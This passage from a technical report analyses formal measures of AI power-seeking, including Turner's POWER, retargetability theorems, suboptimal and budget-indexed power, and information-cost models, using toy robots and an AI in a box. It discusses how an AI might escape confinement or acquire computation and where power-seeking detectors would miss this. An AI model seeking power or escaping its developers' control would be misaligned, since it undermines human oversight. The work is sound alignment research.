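Turner came to doubt the step from optimal policies to trained systems. In the AXRP interview he called optimal policies "pretty unrealistic" for real-world settings and said he did not think the 2021 paper alone should much change anyone's estimate of the risk from AI. He expected his then-unpublished work on retargetability to close much of the gap between optimal policies and trained systems.

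He later became more critical. On TurnTrout he describes the optimal-policy approach as "misleading as an alignment frame" and says that the retargetability paper, unlike its predecessor, has a chance of applying to realistic agents. He had once defended the study of optimal agents as a simplified first step towards the real problem, but he has since withdrawn that defence and called it a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans towards goals of its own.

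A footnote to the retargetability paper already gives one reason for the change. The reward adjusts the network during training, but nothing guarantees that the network will adopt the reward as its goal. If it doesn't, more training need not bring the system closer to the optimal policy for that reward, as the argument from training assumes. Retargetability survives this objection better, because it requires only that training on different rewards produce systems that choose differently. Even then, the theorem is about the proportion of parameter settings that lead to a choice, and it doesn't predict which setting a developer will use. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly distinguishes whether instrumental convergence is true from how useful it is for prediction, and argues that it predicts more where agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute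 power.

### Would the robot buy computation?

Even if all the theorems held for real systems, they would show that limited agents often choose to stay alive and keep their options open, but not that an agent gains power when it gains computation. This is because Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent chooses optimally, but still define seeking power as moving towards states with a high average *optimal* value.

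The robot's offer shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the robot is offered 400 extra checks in exchange for the attic, one of the ten rooms, and correctly works out which choice has the better expected result. If the porch has the highest reward of the eleven places, the robot stays put and the offer makes no difference. If one of the nine other rooms has the highest reward, the robot accepts, because it loses nothing by giving up the attic and the extra checks make it more likely to get in. It can have a reason to refuse only if the attic has the highest reward. So among the shuffles of any eleven different rewards, the robot accepts in at least nine-elevenths and refuses in at most one-eleventh.

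The robot's decision rule is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, with $n = 9$. Any goal that makes it refuse to buy computation has the highest reward in the attic, and swapping that reward with the reward of any of the nine other rooms makes it buy. Their theorem therefore implies that the robot will buy computation under most goals. But by the definition of power in the same paper, buying computation means turning down power.

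There is the same gap between Turner's informal case for worrying about AI and POWER. In response to the claim that an AI could never take over the world, his dissertation lists advantages such a system might have, including reasoning up to a million times faster than the brain's, reliable memory that is easy to extend, and the ability to rewrite its own implementation. These are the three gains to which POWER gives no value.

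A defender can reply that the dispute is only about the word "power". POWER covers survival and options, and a separate theory can cover the demand for computation, with the retargetability theorem as a promising start. This reply is fair from someone who uses POWER to compare positions, but less convincing from someone who uses it to make Bostrom's whole list precise or to detect power-seeking in an AI system. Such a detector would not flag the robot on the porch when it made a trade that improved its expected result by 30%.

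## The view that power depends on the plans an agent can find

The year before the AXRP interview, Turner had proposed a measure of power that does depend on the player. He described it in a short talk on 28 June 2020, and the transcript is on the forum LessWrong under his username, TurnTrout. He asked his audience to imagine that a dozen soldiers were about to shoot them. Anyone in that position would feel close to powerless, but their average optimal value, the quantity behind POWER, is probably still quite high. Turner argued that human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate every soldier who was watching. The optimal policy for each goal would begin with those twitches and then pursue the goal.

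Suppose that death is one lasting state, a living person can settle in any of nine others, and rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. A far-sighted person who is free then has a POWER of 10/11, the average of the highest of ten draws. Their POWER is almost the same in front of the firing squad, because the twitches that would save them take only a moment. But if they can't find the twitches, they can reach only death, which has an average reward of 1/2.

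Readers of the transcript disagreed about whether such twitches exist. One thought epilepsy made it likely, while another found it plausible but would not call it probable. Turner and colleagues use a less speculative example in an appendix to their 2021 paper. Anyone who reads the paper has an available policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but they think it would be a mistake to conclude that the reader has much power to win. The example works best for scratch cards, where the winning card is already in the shop. If the model treats the draw as a chance event after the sale, no policy wins often and POWER is low anyway.

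In the talk, Turner's preferred solution was to measure how well a particular learning algorithm would do, instead of the best possible plans. The algorithm receives a goal and a history of observations, and it returns a policy. An agent's power in a situation is the algorithm's average success over many goals, given the history that led there. An algorithm of about human ability would not find the twitches, so by this measure the prisoner has little power.

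Turner thought that this view also made sense of power in a universe where everyone will take only one course of action. Saying that a person could have done something else then means that the same algorithm would have chosen differently given a different goal. His practical motive for defining human power was that people might want to judge designs for AI systems by whether they respect it.

### The policy-finder

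In the appendix, Turner and colleagues formalize this idea with a function called pol, the agent's policy-finder, which takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy. They informally describe this as the best policy that the agent knows about. The policy-finder reflects everything that affects which plan the agent finds for a goal, including what it has learned about the world, how long it can think and how good its methods are. Policies may include random choices, so the policy-finder of an agent that knows nothing can return "pick any action".

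Suboptimal POWER is the average result of the policies that the policy-finder returns:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R,\,a,\,s'}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right].$$

The calculation starts by drawing a goal $R$ from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and giving it to the policy-finder, which returns a policy. From state $s$, that policy takes an action $a$ that leads to a next state $s'$. The total discounted reward the policy earns from $s'$ onwards, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, gives an average reward per step. The score is the mean of this average over goals and over any randomness in the first step.

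The formula is equivalent to the one for POWER except for the policy. A policy's value at $s$ is the reward at $s$ plus γ times its expected value at the next state. The original formula subtracts $R(s)$ from this value and multiplies by (1−γ)/γ, which leaves 1−γ times the expected value at the next state. The limit matters only when γ equals 1, where the total reward may be infinite and the limit gives the long-run average reward instead. If the policy-finder returns an optimal policy for every goal, suboptimal POWER equals POWER.

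With this definition, a beginner and a grandmaster who take over the same chess position no longer have the same score. A faster processor or better software raises an agent's score if it leads the policy-finder to better policies. Extra memory can also raise the score if the agent uses it while planning, but it doesn't help while the agent is acting, because the policies that pol returns depend only on the current state.

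### A world with two hidden actions

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a world with few states and $10^{10^{10}}$ actions (1 followed by ten billion zeros). At the start, half the actions lead to a left branch and half to a right branch. On the left branch, half the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right branch, one action leads to end state 3, another leads to end state 4, and all the others lead to end state 5. Once the agent is in an end state, it stays there.

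The agent has a simulator of this world that it can run but can't look inside. It knows nothing at first, so it tries actions at random. It soon learns how to reach both branches and end states 1, 2 and 5, but it has practically no chance of finding the way to 3 or 4. A trillion tries a second for the age of the universe would cover fewer than $10^{30}$ actions.

The appendix compares three policy-finders for this world at γ = 1, where only the end state matters. An agent that hasn't used its simulator yet has a policy-finder that returns the same random policy for every goal. That policy doesn't depend on the rewards, so its average result is the mean of one draw. An agent that has learned everything except how to reach end states 3 and 4 goes to the best of the other three. An agent that has solved the whole world goes to the best of all five.

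With uniform rewards, the $n/(n+1)$ rule from the porch example gives these scores:

| Policy-finder | At the start | On the left branch | On the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cannot find end states 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The ranking of the two branches reverses between the second row and the third. On the left branch, the limited agent and the optimal agent both choose between two end states, so both score 2/3. On the right branch, the optimal agent chooses between three end states and scores 3/4, while the limited agent ends up in state 5 whatever its goal is and scores 1/2. The limited agent therefore seeks suboptimal POWER by going left, although going right would lead to more POWER. If it found one of the two hidden actions, both branches would score 2/3 for it.

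The agents' choices follow the same pattern. The limited agent goes left whenever end state 1 or 2 has the highest reward of the three states it can find, which happens for two-thirds of goals. The optimal agent goes right for three-fifths of goals. An observer who assumed that the limited agent was optimal would expect it to go right more often than left, and would mistake its usual move to the left for a loss of power.

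The limited agent in this world doesn't know what the actions do. The robot on the porch can read everything it needs on the notice, but lacks only the computation to use it. An agent with a poor policy-finder may lack either knowledge or computation, and suboptimal POWER doesn't distinguish between the two, so a low score doesn't show whether a faster computer would help.

### A better policy-finder is not a better state

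Turner and colleagues end the appendix by noting that limited agents can gain power by improving their policy-finder or by moving to states with higher suboptimal POWER. Only moving to a better state counts as seeking power under the formal definition, which ranks actions by the scores of the states they lead to and uses the same policy-finder for every state. An agent at the start of the two-branch world could raise its score from 3/4 to 5/6 without moving if it learned the two hidden actions. But the model contains no action for learning them, so the definition cannot classify this as power-seeking.

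The robot's offer shows how much this leaves out. If the robot refuses, its score, averaged over the 1,000 possible codes, is 0.1 × 11/12 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 0.5417, as before. If it accepts, the definition moves it to a state with one room fewer and keeps the 100-check policy-finder, so its score is 0.1 × 10/11 + 0.9 × 1/2, or about 0.5409, and refusing is still the power-seeking action.

Using a policy-finder with 500 checks doesn't help, because it applies to both choices, so refusing scores about 0.708 and accepting about 0.705. The robot's real gain, from 0.542 to 0.705, appears only if the 500-check policy-finder is used for accepting and the other for refusing. The definition would therefore need a policy-finder that varies with the state.

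The version in the talk is more flexible because the algorithm's input includes the agent's history. Suppose a manual in a locked room lists the two hidden actions. Reading it adds to the agent's history, and the same algorithm then finds better policies, so unlocking the room could count as seeking power. The 2021 definition does not include history as an input, so under that definition reading the manual replaces one policy-finder with another. Neither version counts buying a faster computer as a gain in power, because both evaluate a single algorithm throughout.

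In the AXRP interview, Filan said that an agent trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible seems to need a great many computers, yet its optimal policy is simply to write down the correct digits. Turner agreed that average optimal value hides some of what people mean by power, and gave the lottery as an example. He said he had relaxed definitions that dealt with this better. But he thought the problem with computers also arose partly because the formal models don't represent an agent thinking about its own thinking, for instance about what it could do with more computers.

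If Turner is right about that, replacing optimal policies with findable ones solves only part of the problem. Turner reprinted the definition in an appendix to his dissertation, but in the dissertation's work on retargetability he went back to measuring power by average optimal value.

### Questions from the audience

After the talk, Filan asked about agents that have finished training. He said a learning algorithm is clearly a function of a goal and a history, but a network that has learned to play an Atari game and is now just playing it is not clearly one. The network may have a goal somewhere in its weights, and changing some of them might redirect it, but that isn't obvious.

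Filan's question also raises a problem for the formal definition. A policy-finder has to return a policy for every goal, and the obvious choice for such a network is one that always returns the policy the network already follows. But every policy-finder that ignores its input gets the same score, so a network that plays Atari expertly would have exactly as much power as a program that presses buttons at random. The agent visits the same states whatever the rewards are, and under uniform rewards each visited state's reward averages 1/2, so the score is 1/2 from every state.

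One could instead retrain the network for each goal and score the results. That gives a more sensible number, but it measures what the developers can do with their training algorithm, and the deployed network can't retrain itself. A system that follows written instructions is closer to Turner's picture, since a user can give it many goals. The average then measures what the user can do with the system, which may differ from what the system could do for a goal of its own.

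Turner replied that dividing an agent into a goal and an algorithm can be a useful abstraction even where it isn't literally true. He wanted to understand what people have in mind when they think about power, and for the time being he saw the definition as a conceptual tool. He agreed that anyone who tried to apply it to a real agent, by working out its algorithm and where its goal goes in, would have to worry about Filan's point. His answer is reasonable for people, because we often ask what someone could do if they wanted something else. It helps less with AI systems, where the definition, much like the retargetability theorem, requires a goal that somebody could change.

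Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked about the average over goals, which depends on how much weight each goal gets. Someone who sampled only strange goals, such as wanting to be unable to do things, would not find the usual drive for power. Turner answered that in a world with finitely many states one can spread the weight evenly, and that this recovers the normal notion of power.

The 2021 paper later addressed the problem by comparing all the shuffles of a goal. That method relies on optimal policies, which pursue the highest reward wherever a shuffle puts it. A limited policy-finder may do well on some goals and badly on others, so its score can depend heavily on which goals are averaged. The appendix gives a definition and a worked example, but no theorem about which states tend to have more suboptimal POWER.

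Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked how an agent's power could ever change. If an AI system can already think of a good plan for getting out of the box its developers keep it in, it seems to have the power of an escaped system while it is still inside. This makes it hard to say that the system gains power when it gets out.

For optimal policies, Miles is nearly right mathematically. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent in an unlocked box therefore has almost the same POWER as one standing beside the box.

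Turner called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. He said an agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect to gain power, just as a rational person can't expect their confidence in a claim to rise. If they did, they should already be more confident. The agent can still be surprised, though. If it is confined and can't escape, or thinks it can't, and someone then lets it out, it will see itself as having much more power than before.

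Suboptimal POWER can represent such a surprise. Suppose there are nine places to settle outside the box and the agent's policy-finder doesn't include lifting the lid. The agent then scores 1/2 inside and 10/11 outside, so its score rises when someone opens the box, even though its policy-finder hasn't changed. If the policy-finder does include lifting the lid, a far-sighted agent scores 10/11 in both places, and Miles's point holds.

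That is less damaging to the definition of seeking power than it sounds, because the definition compares actions, not the agent's power before and after. If the guards are going to weld the lid shut tomorrow, climbing out today leads to a much higher score than staying put. But comparing actions doesn't solve the problem with computers. Although an agent that knows how to lift the lid also knows what it will do outside, one that can buy a faster computer doesn't yet know the plans the computer will help it find.

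Ben Pace, also of LessWrong, thought that much depended on the notion of an attainable policy. He had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human could find, and it seemed no easier for AI systems. At some point an AI would be able to take more control of the world than before, and he didn't know how to measure when such plans became attainable.

In the two-branch world, finding just two of the $10^{10^{10}}$ actions is enough to reverse which branch gives the agent more power. An observer who knew almost everything about the agent, but not whether it had found those two, could not tell which branch it would take to seek power.

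Turner began his reply by asking Pace to imagine an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, perhaps by the Legg–Hutter metric, which scores an agent's average performance across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. One could then test the algorithm with many reward functions. It would not have to be boundedly optimal, meaning the best program its hardware could run. But algorithms with equal scores can be good at different things, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether one of them would find a particular way past a dozen soldiers.

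Turner also suggested limiting how much history the algorithm gets, so that it couldn't learn from unlimited data, and how long it can search. He said he had no clean answers yet. Still, a time limit replaces part of the vague question of what an agent can find with a number, and a faster computer would let the agent search further before the time ran out.

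## The view that power should be measured at a stated budget

Turner's idea of a time limit leads to a measure that takes the limit as an input. On this view, a power score means little unless it is stated with a budget, meaning the computation or memory the agent can use to choose its actions. Under such a measure, gaining computation can raise an agent's score.

### Buying computation as a move

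Making the budget part of the state is the simplest way to include such a gain in suboptimal POWER. The construction below is original to this report and extends the definition in Turner and colleagues' appendix.

A state becomes a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the agent's situation in the world, as before, and $b$ is its budget. The policy-finder takes the budget as an extra input and returns $\text{pol}(R,\gamma,b)$, the policy that the agent finds for goal $R$ when it has $b$ to spend. The agent follows this policy until its budget changes, and then it plans again. Budget-indexed power is the average result:

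$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,b,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R,\,a,\,(s',b')}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}}\big((s',b'),\gamma^*\big)\right].$$

Here $V_R^{\text{pol}}$ is the total discounted reward that this agent earns, including what it earns from new plans after its budget changes. The rest of the formula is the same as for suboptimal POWER. Buying a faster computer moves the agent from $(s,b)$ to $(s',b')$, and an observer can compare this move with any other by comparing the scores of the resulting pairs.

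The robot on the porch shows the difference. With ten rooms and $b$ checks, its score, averaged over the 1,000 possible codes, is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{1000}\left(\frac{11}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

for any $b$ up to 1,000, so each extra check adds 1/2,400. Refusing the offer of 400 checks for one room leaves the robot at 0.542, and accepting moves it to a pair with a score of 0.705, so accepting is now the power-seeking action. Someone who took checks away from the robot would lower its power.

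The reward function must depend on $s$ alone. If every pair $(s, b)$ had its own random reward, each budget would count as another place to settle, and the robot would gain power from extra checks that it never used. If the agent can use its budget only for thinking and the policy-finder returns an optimal policy at every budget, $b$ makes no difference and the score equals POWER.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* contains part of this idea. One of its definitions ranks options by the sets of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) they make available. An option gives more power than another if its set includes every lottery in the other's set and at least one more. The paper mentions money, energy and compute as resources that could make an agent more powerful in this sense. But compute enlarges the set only if the set is limited to what the agent can find within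 its budget, rather than including everything that some policy could achieve.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a system's grasp of a task as the levels of performance it can reach at each budget of work. He also fixes how much outside information the system may receive, because a hint can replace work. In his example, a program accepts exactly one string of $n$ bits, and the system has to find it by testing candidates. Each bit of the answer given in advance halves the search. Likewise, telling the robot at the door which half of the list contains the code helps as much as doubling its checks from 100 to 200. Stating both limits makes it possible to distinguish the effect of more work from the effect of outside information.

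Better software can enter the state the way a bigger budget does, as a third component alongside $s$ and $b$. Sunehag gives an example of a short program that saves a lot of computation. Each cell in a row holds 0 or 1, and at each step every cell is replaced by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Predicting one cell after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the answer is the sum, by the same rule, of the starting values of the cell and the one that many places to its right. A program that uses this fact moves 1,024 cells along the row and adds two numbers. An agent with a budget of 2,000 operations can answer with the short program but not by simulation, so installing the program raises its score on this task. The program would not help with most other tasks, and finding it takes additional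 work, which Sunehag counts separately.

### Search time and depth

Time is a natural unit for the budget. An anytime algorithm returns the best answer it has found so far whenever a user stops it, as many chess programs do. For such an algorithm, $b$ can be the number of seconds or steps before it is stopped.

Computer scientists have long studied how an agent should decide when to stop thinking. *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, is a standard reference. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises their theory, the value of a computation is the improvement the agent can expect in its decision from doing the computation and then continuing to think in the best way, minus a penalty for all that thinking. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

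*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) models this choice as its own MDP. The states are the results of the agent's computations so far. At each step, the agent either does another computation, which lowers its utility by $c$, or stops and takes the option that now looks best. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the option the agent takes, minus $c$ times the expected number of computations.

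Suppose the best room is worth 5/12 more than the porch and each check carries a penalty of 0.0006. The first check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the code, so its expected gain is about 0.0004, which is less than the penalty. A robot that considered only the next check would never start. But searching until it finds the code takes 500.5 checks on average, for a total penalty of 0.300 and a gain of 0.417. The robot should therefore start and continue until it finds the code, because each failure makes the next candidate more likely to be right.

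Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this shortsighted rule recommends another computation, the best rule does too, so the shortsighted rule's only error is a tendency to stop too early. They also prove that the best rule's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing the answer for certain, divided by $c$. For the robot this limit is about 694 checks. The actual number can exceed the limit by any amount when the evidence stays evenly balanced.

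Raising the budget from $b$ to $b'$ changes budget-indexed power by the average, over goals, of the value of the extra computation, before subtracting any penalty for computing. Hay and colleagues also say that a modeller can impose a deadline or a budget by including the elapsed time or the amount of the budget already used in the state. The pair $(s,b)$ uses the same method, but Hay and colleagues apply it to how an agent should think about one decision. They don't average over goals or rank actions by the budgets they lead to.

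The budget can also be a planning depth, the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. The formula for POWER does not account for planning depth, because a low discount factor γ makes an agent shortsighted by changing what it wants rather than what it can work out.

Suppose a robot can go left to a room with a reward of 0.3 at every step, or go right through nine empty passages to a vault with a reward of 1 at every step, which it reaches on the tenth step. With γ = 0.99, the room is worth 29.7 and the vault 90.4, so the optimal policy goes right. A planner with the same γ that looks only five steps ahead finds no reward on the right and goes left. With γ = 0.5, the room is worth 0.3 and the vault about 0.002, so the optimal policy also goes left.

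A faster computer affects only the robot with γ = 0.99, which turns right and about triples its total if it can look at least 14 steps ahead. The robot with γ = 0.5 already makes the best choice by its own goal, so no amount of computation would change it. An optimal-policy measure with a lower γ therefore describes ideal agents that care less about the future, not limited agents.

Depth and time are also very different units for a budget. In a building where every room has four doors, there are 1,024 routes five steps long and about 268 million routes 14 steps long. An agent that checks every route gains only half a step of depth when its processor becomes twice as fast. The same speedup can look large or tiny depending on whether the modeller writes the budget $b$ in seconds or in steps ahead.

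### A budget in bits

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun measure the effort of deciding in units of information. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), they treat a decision-maker as a machine that changes its physical state when it computes, and weigh the utility it gains against the effort the change takes. When computation takes no effort, their theory reduces to ordinary maximisation of expected utility.

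The agent starts with a prior $p_0$, which gives the probability that it would choose each policy before it thinks at all. Thinking turns $p_0$ into a new set of probabilities $p$. The cost of thinking is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $\text{KL}(p\|p_0)$, which measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$. If $V(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ for the agent's goal, the agent chooses $p$ to maximise

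$$\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,V(\pi) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p\|p_0).$$

The number β sets the exchange rate between information and utility, so 1/β is the price of a unit of information, and a larger β means cheaper thinking. The best choice, $p_\beta$, gives each policy a probability proportional to $p_0(\pi)\exp(\beta V(\pi))$. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that the agent's net result is then

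$$F(\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_\pi p_0(\pi)\exp\big(\beta V(\pi)\big).$$

(The paper uses α for β and $Q$ for $p_0$.) As β approaches 0, the penalty for thinking outweighs its benefit, and $F$ approaches the average value of a policy drawn from the prior. As β grows without limit, $F$ approaches the value of the best policy. Averaging $F$ over goals gives a measure of power at budget β, which ranges from the score of an agent that acts without deliberating to the score of an optimal policy.

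The derivative of $F$ is the marginal value of computation:

$$\frac{dF}{d\beta} = \frac{\text{KL}(p_\beta\|p_0)}{\beta^2}.$$

$F$ subtracts a penalty of $1/\beta$ for each unit of information the agent uses. The agent uses $\text{KL}(p_\beta\|p_0)$ units, and the penalty per unit falls at rate $1/\beta^2$ as $\beta$ rises, so the derivative of $F$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\text{KL}(p_\beta\|p_0)/\beta^2$. Neither factor is ever negative, so raising $\beta$ never lowers $F$. When there are finitely many policies and the prior gives the best one some chance, the divergence has an upper limit, so the derivative shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ grows. An agent whose penalty is already close to zero therefore gains almost nothing from reducing it further. Optimal-policy measures assign no value to computation because they describe the limit $\beta \to \infty$.

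The curve can take a while to flatten. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, of which one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and the prior treats them all alike. The formulas then give these figures:

| β | Chance of choosing the right plan | Net result $F$ | Marginal value $dF/d\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.106 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.064 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.655 | 0.017 |
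| 100 | almost 1 | 0.931 | 0.0007 |

The marginal value of computation rises sixtyfold before it falls. A little more computation is nearly worthless to a very weak agent because the agent still won't find the plan. Near β = 0, the marginal value is half the variance of the plans' values under the prior, so it is also small when most plans are about equally good. Ortega and colleagues simulate an easier case, with a million plans whose values are spread between 0 and 1, and find diminishing returns to extra search.

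At β = 100, the agent almost certainly finds the plan, but $F$ is still below 1 because it subtracts a penalty for computation. Measuring power at $(s,b)$ requires the value the agent achieves, without that penalty. The achieved value also rises with β, at a rate equal to the variance of the policies' values under $p_\beta$. This variance is never negative, and it vanishes once the agent reliably picks the best plan.

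β does not count operations. To connect information with work, Ortega and colleagues imagine an agent that draws candidates at random until it hits a target. If a fraction $q$ of the candidates would do, it needs $1/q$ draws on average, and the information cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Finding one plan in 1,000 costs about ten bits, and finding one in 2,000 costs only one bit more although it takes twice as many draws. A fixed price per bit therefore makes long searches look much cheaper than a fixed price per operation does.

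Ortega and colleagues prefer this approach to Russell and Wefald's because they think that reasoning about how much to reason leads to an endless regress. An agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for thinking faces a new problem, usually harder than the original, and solving it incurs a penalty too. They instead picture an agent that tries to do its best until it is interrupted at a moment it can't foresee. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) adds that, to an outside observer, the interrupted agent looks as if it had been maximising $F$.

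The objection is weaker when the purpose is to measure power, because the observer calculates the score, not the agent. An observer can work out how well a robot would do with 500 checks without the robot having to think about its own thinking. The robot does have to do that to know whether to accept the offer, but this is a question about what the robot will do, not about how much power it has.

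### Information that an agent can use

Empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions carry to its later observations, needs a different fix because its definition includes no policies or goals. One possible fix is to change how information is measured. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, since someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute.

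They represent an observer by the set of prediction rules it is able to use, which they write $\mathcal{V}$. A rule assigns probabilities to the possible values of some unknown $Y$, with or without seeing a clue $X$. The observer's uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$ is the average surprise under the best rule in its set, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the true value. The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is how much the clue reduces the uncertainty:

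$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise it can be smaller, and computation can increase it, which is impossible in Shannon's theory. For example, decrypting a message lets a reader use much more of the information it already contains. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the framework's key strength as the range of comparisons it puts on a single scale, bits of usable information.

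The notice on the robot's door carries log₂(1,000), or about 9.97, bits of information about the code. A robot that can't make any checks can use none of it. With 100 checks, the robot finds the code one time in ten and is otherwise left with 900 equally likely candidates, so its uncertainty averages 8.83 bits and the notice gives it 1.13 usable bits. With 500 checks it gets 5.48 usable bits, and with 999 it gets the full 9.97.

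Replacing Shannon information with usable information in the definition of empowerment would make the measure depend on a stated budget, but the modeller would have to choose whether to measure information from actions to outcomes or from outcomes to actions. Shannon information is the same in both directions, but usable information can differ, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to reverse.

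A hypothetical lift has 1,000 codes, each of which takes the passenger to a different floor according to a scrambled rule. The passenger can work out where any given code leads with one calculation, but can find the code for a given floor only by trying one code after another. Ordinary empowerment is 9.97 bits, because every floor is within reach. Usable information from code to floor is also 9.97 bits for anyone who can do one calculation. Usable information from floor to code is 1.13 bits for a passenger who has time for 100 calculations. The last number fits the idea of power as the ability to achieve goals, because this passenger usually can't find the code for the floor they want.

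Such a measure could also fall when the agent becomes more capable. Xu and colleagues prove that $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$ never rise when the observer gains new rules, but the difference between them can rise or fall. Suppose that it rains nine days in ten, and that an observer can only say that rain is certain, impossible or as likely as not. Without a forecast, the observer does best to say "as likely as not", so a perfect forecast is worth one bit. An observer who can use any probability would say 0.9, which leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty for the forecast to remove. A modeller who wants to avoid this could instead score the uncertainty that remains after the clue, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$.

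### Memory as a budget

A corridor is the simplest case in which memory has value. At the entrance, a light shows whether a prize is to the left or right, with equal probability. The agent then walks down the corridor, where it can no longer see the light, and has to turn left or right at the end.

An agent without memory sees the same thing at the end whatever the light showed, so it must turn left with the same probability $q$ in both cases. Its chance of success is $\frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}(1-q)$, which is 1/2 for every $q$. An agent with one bit of memory can store what the light showed and succeed every time, so a second bit doesn't improve its chance of success.

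To turn this into a power score, suppose the two turns lead to a study and a bedroom, the light shows which turn leads to which room, and each room's reward is a uniform random draw. Without memory, the agent is equally likely to end up in either room and scores 1/2. With one bit, it goes to the room it prefers and scores 2/3. If $b$ counts bits of memory, picking up a notebook at the entrance moves the agent from $(s,0)$ to $(s,1)$ and is the power-seeking action.

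With more doors, the value of another bit depends on how many bits the agent already has. If there are eight doors and one prize, an agent with $m$ bits can distinguish $2^m$ cases when it reaches the end, so it can succeed for at most $2^m$ of the eight signals. Its chance of success is 1/8 with no memory, and 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with one, two and three bits. Each bit after the first adds twice as much to that chance as the one before, up to the third, and a fourth adds nothing.

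The corridor requires memory and almost no calculation. The door with the code mainly requires calculation, but memory matters there too. A robot that tests candidates in order needs only ten bits to remember its place in the list. A robot that forgets every result and picks candidates at random will test some of them twice. With 500 checks, it finds the code 39% of the time instead of 50%, so its score is 0.664 instead of 0.708. The budget is therefore better stated as separate numbers for time and storage, since the value of each may depend on the other.

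### What the modeller still has to choose

A score at a stated budget also depends on the algorithm that uses the budget. Sunehag points out that, of two chess engines on the same computer, one may play better when both have little time while the other gains more from extra time. Ranking them then requires saying which budgets matter. He treats one system as having a better grasp than another only if it can reach every level of performance the other can, with no more work. Success rates also complicate the comparison. In one of his examples, two versions of a system succeed on 10% and 40% of their attempts, so the first needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success and the second needs five.

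Under the definition of $(s,b)$, the score need not rise with $b$, because some algorithms choose worse when they run for longer. The modeller could avoid choosing an algorithm by scoring the best program that the machine can run within the budget, a standard known as bounded optimality. But for a door with one particular code, the best program already contains the code and needs a single check. The score would then be 11/12 at any budget, as it was for an optimal policy. The modeller can prevent this by scoring each program over all 1,000 codes together, or by limiting the program's length so that it can't contain the answer. The first repair requires the modeller to choose a set of possible worlds, and the second requires a choice of length limit.

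In the information-cost approach, the prior $p_0$ acts as the algorithm. If the agent already gives the right plan a probability of 1/2, finding it takes one bit instead of ten, and if it gives the plan a probability of 1, finding it takes none. Training and experience change $p_0$, so a measure that holds $p_0$ fixed while β rises counts the value of faster hardware but not of learning. In the world with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, an agent with a uniform prior over actions needs about 33 billion bits to find one particular hidden action. It would need a β in the tens of billions before it pursued the hidden end states, even if they had a reward of 1 and all others had a reward of 0. The marginal value of computation does vanish in the limit, but no real agent with that prior would be near the limit. An agent that has read a manual listing the hidden actions could already be close to it at the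 same β.

The modeller also has to decide how thinking counts against the agent. The robot can make up to 100 checks without penalty. Hay and colleagues subtract a penalty for every computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider an agent that must divide limited resources among planning how to solve a problem, solving it and carrying out the solution, so planning leaves less for the other two.

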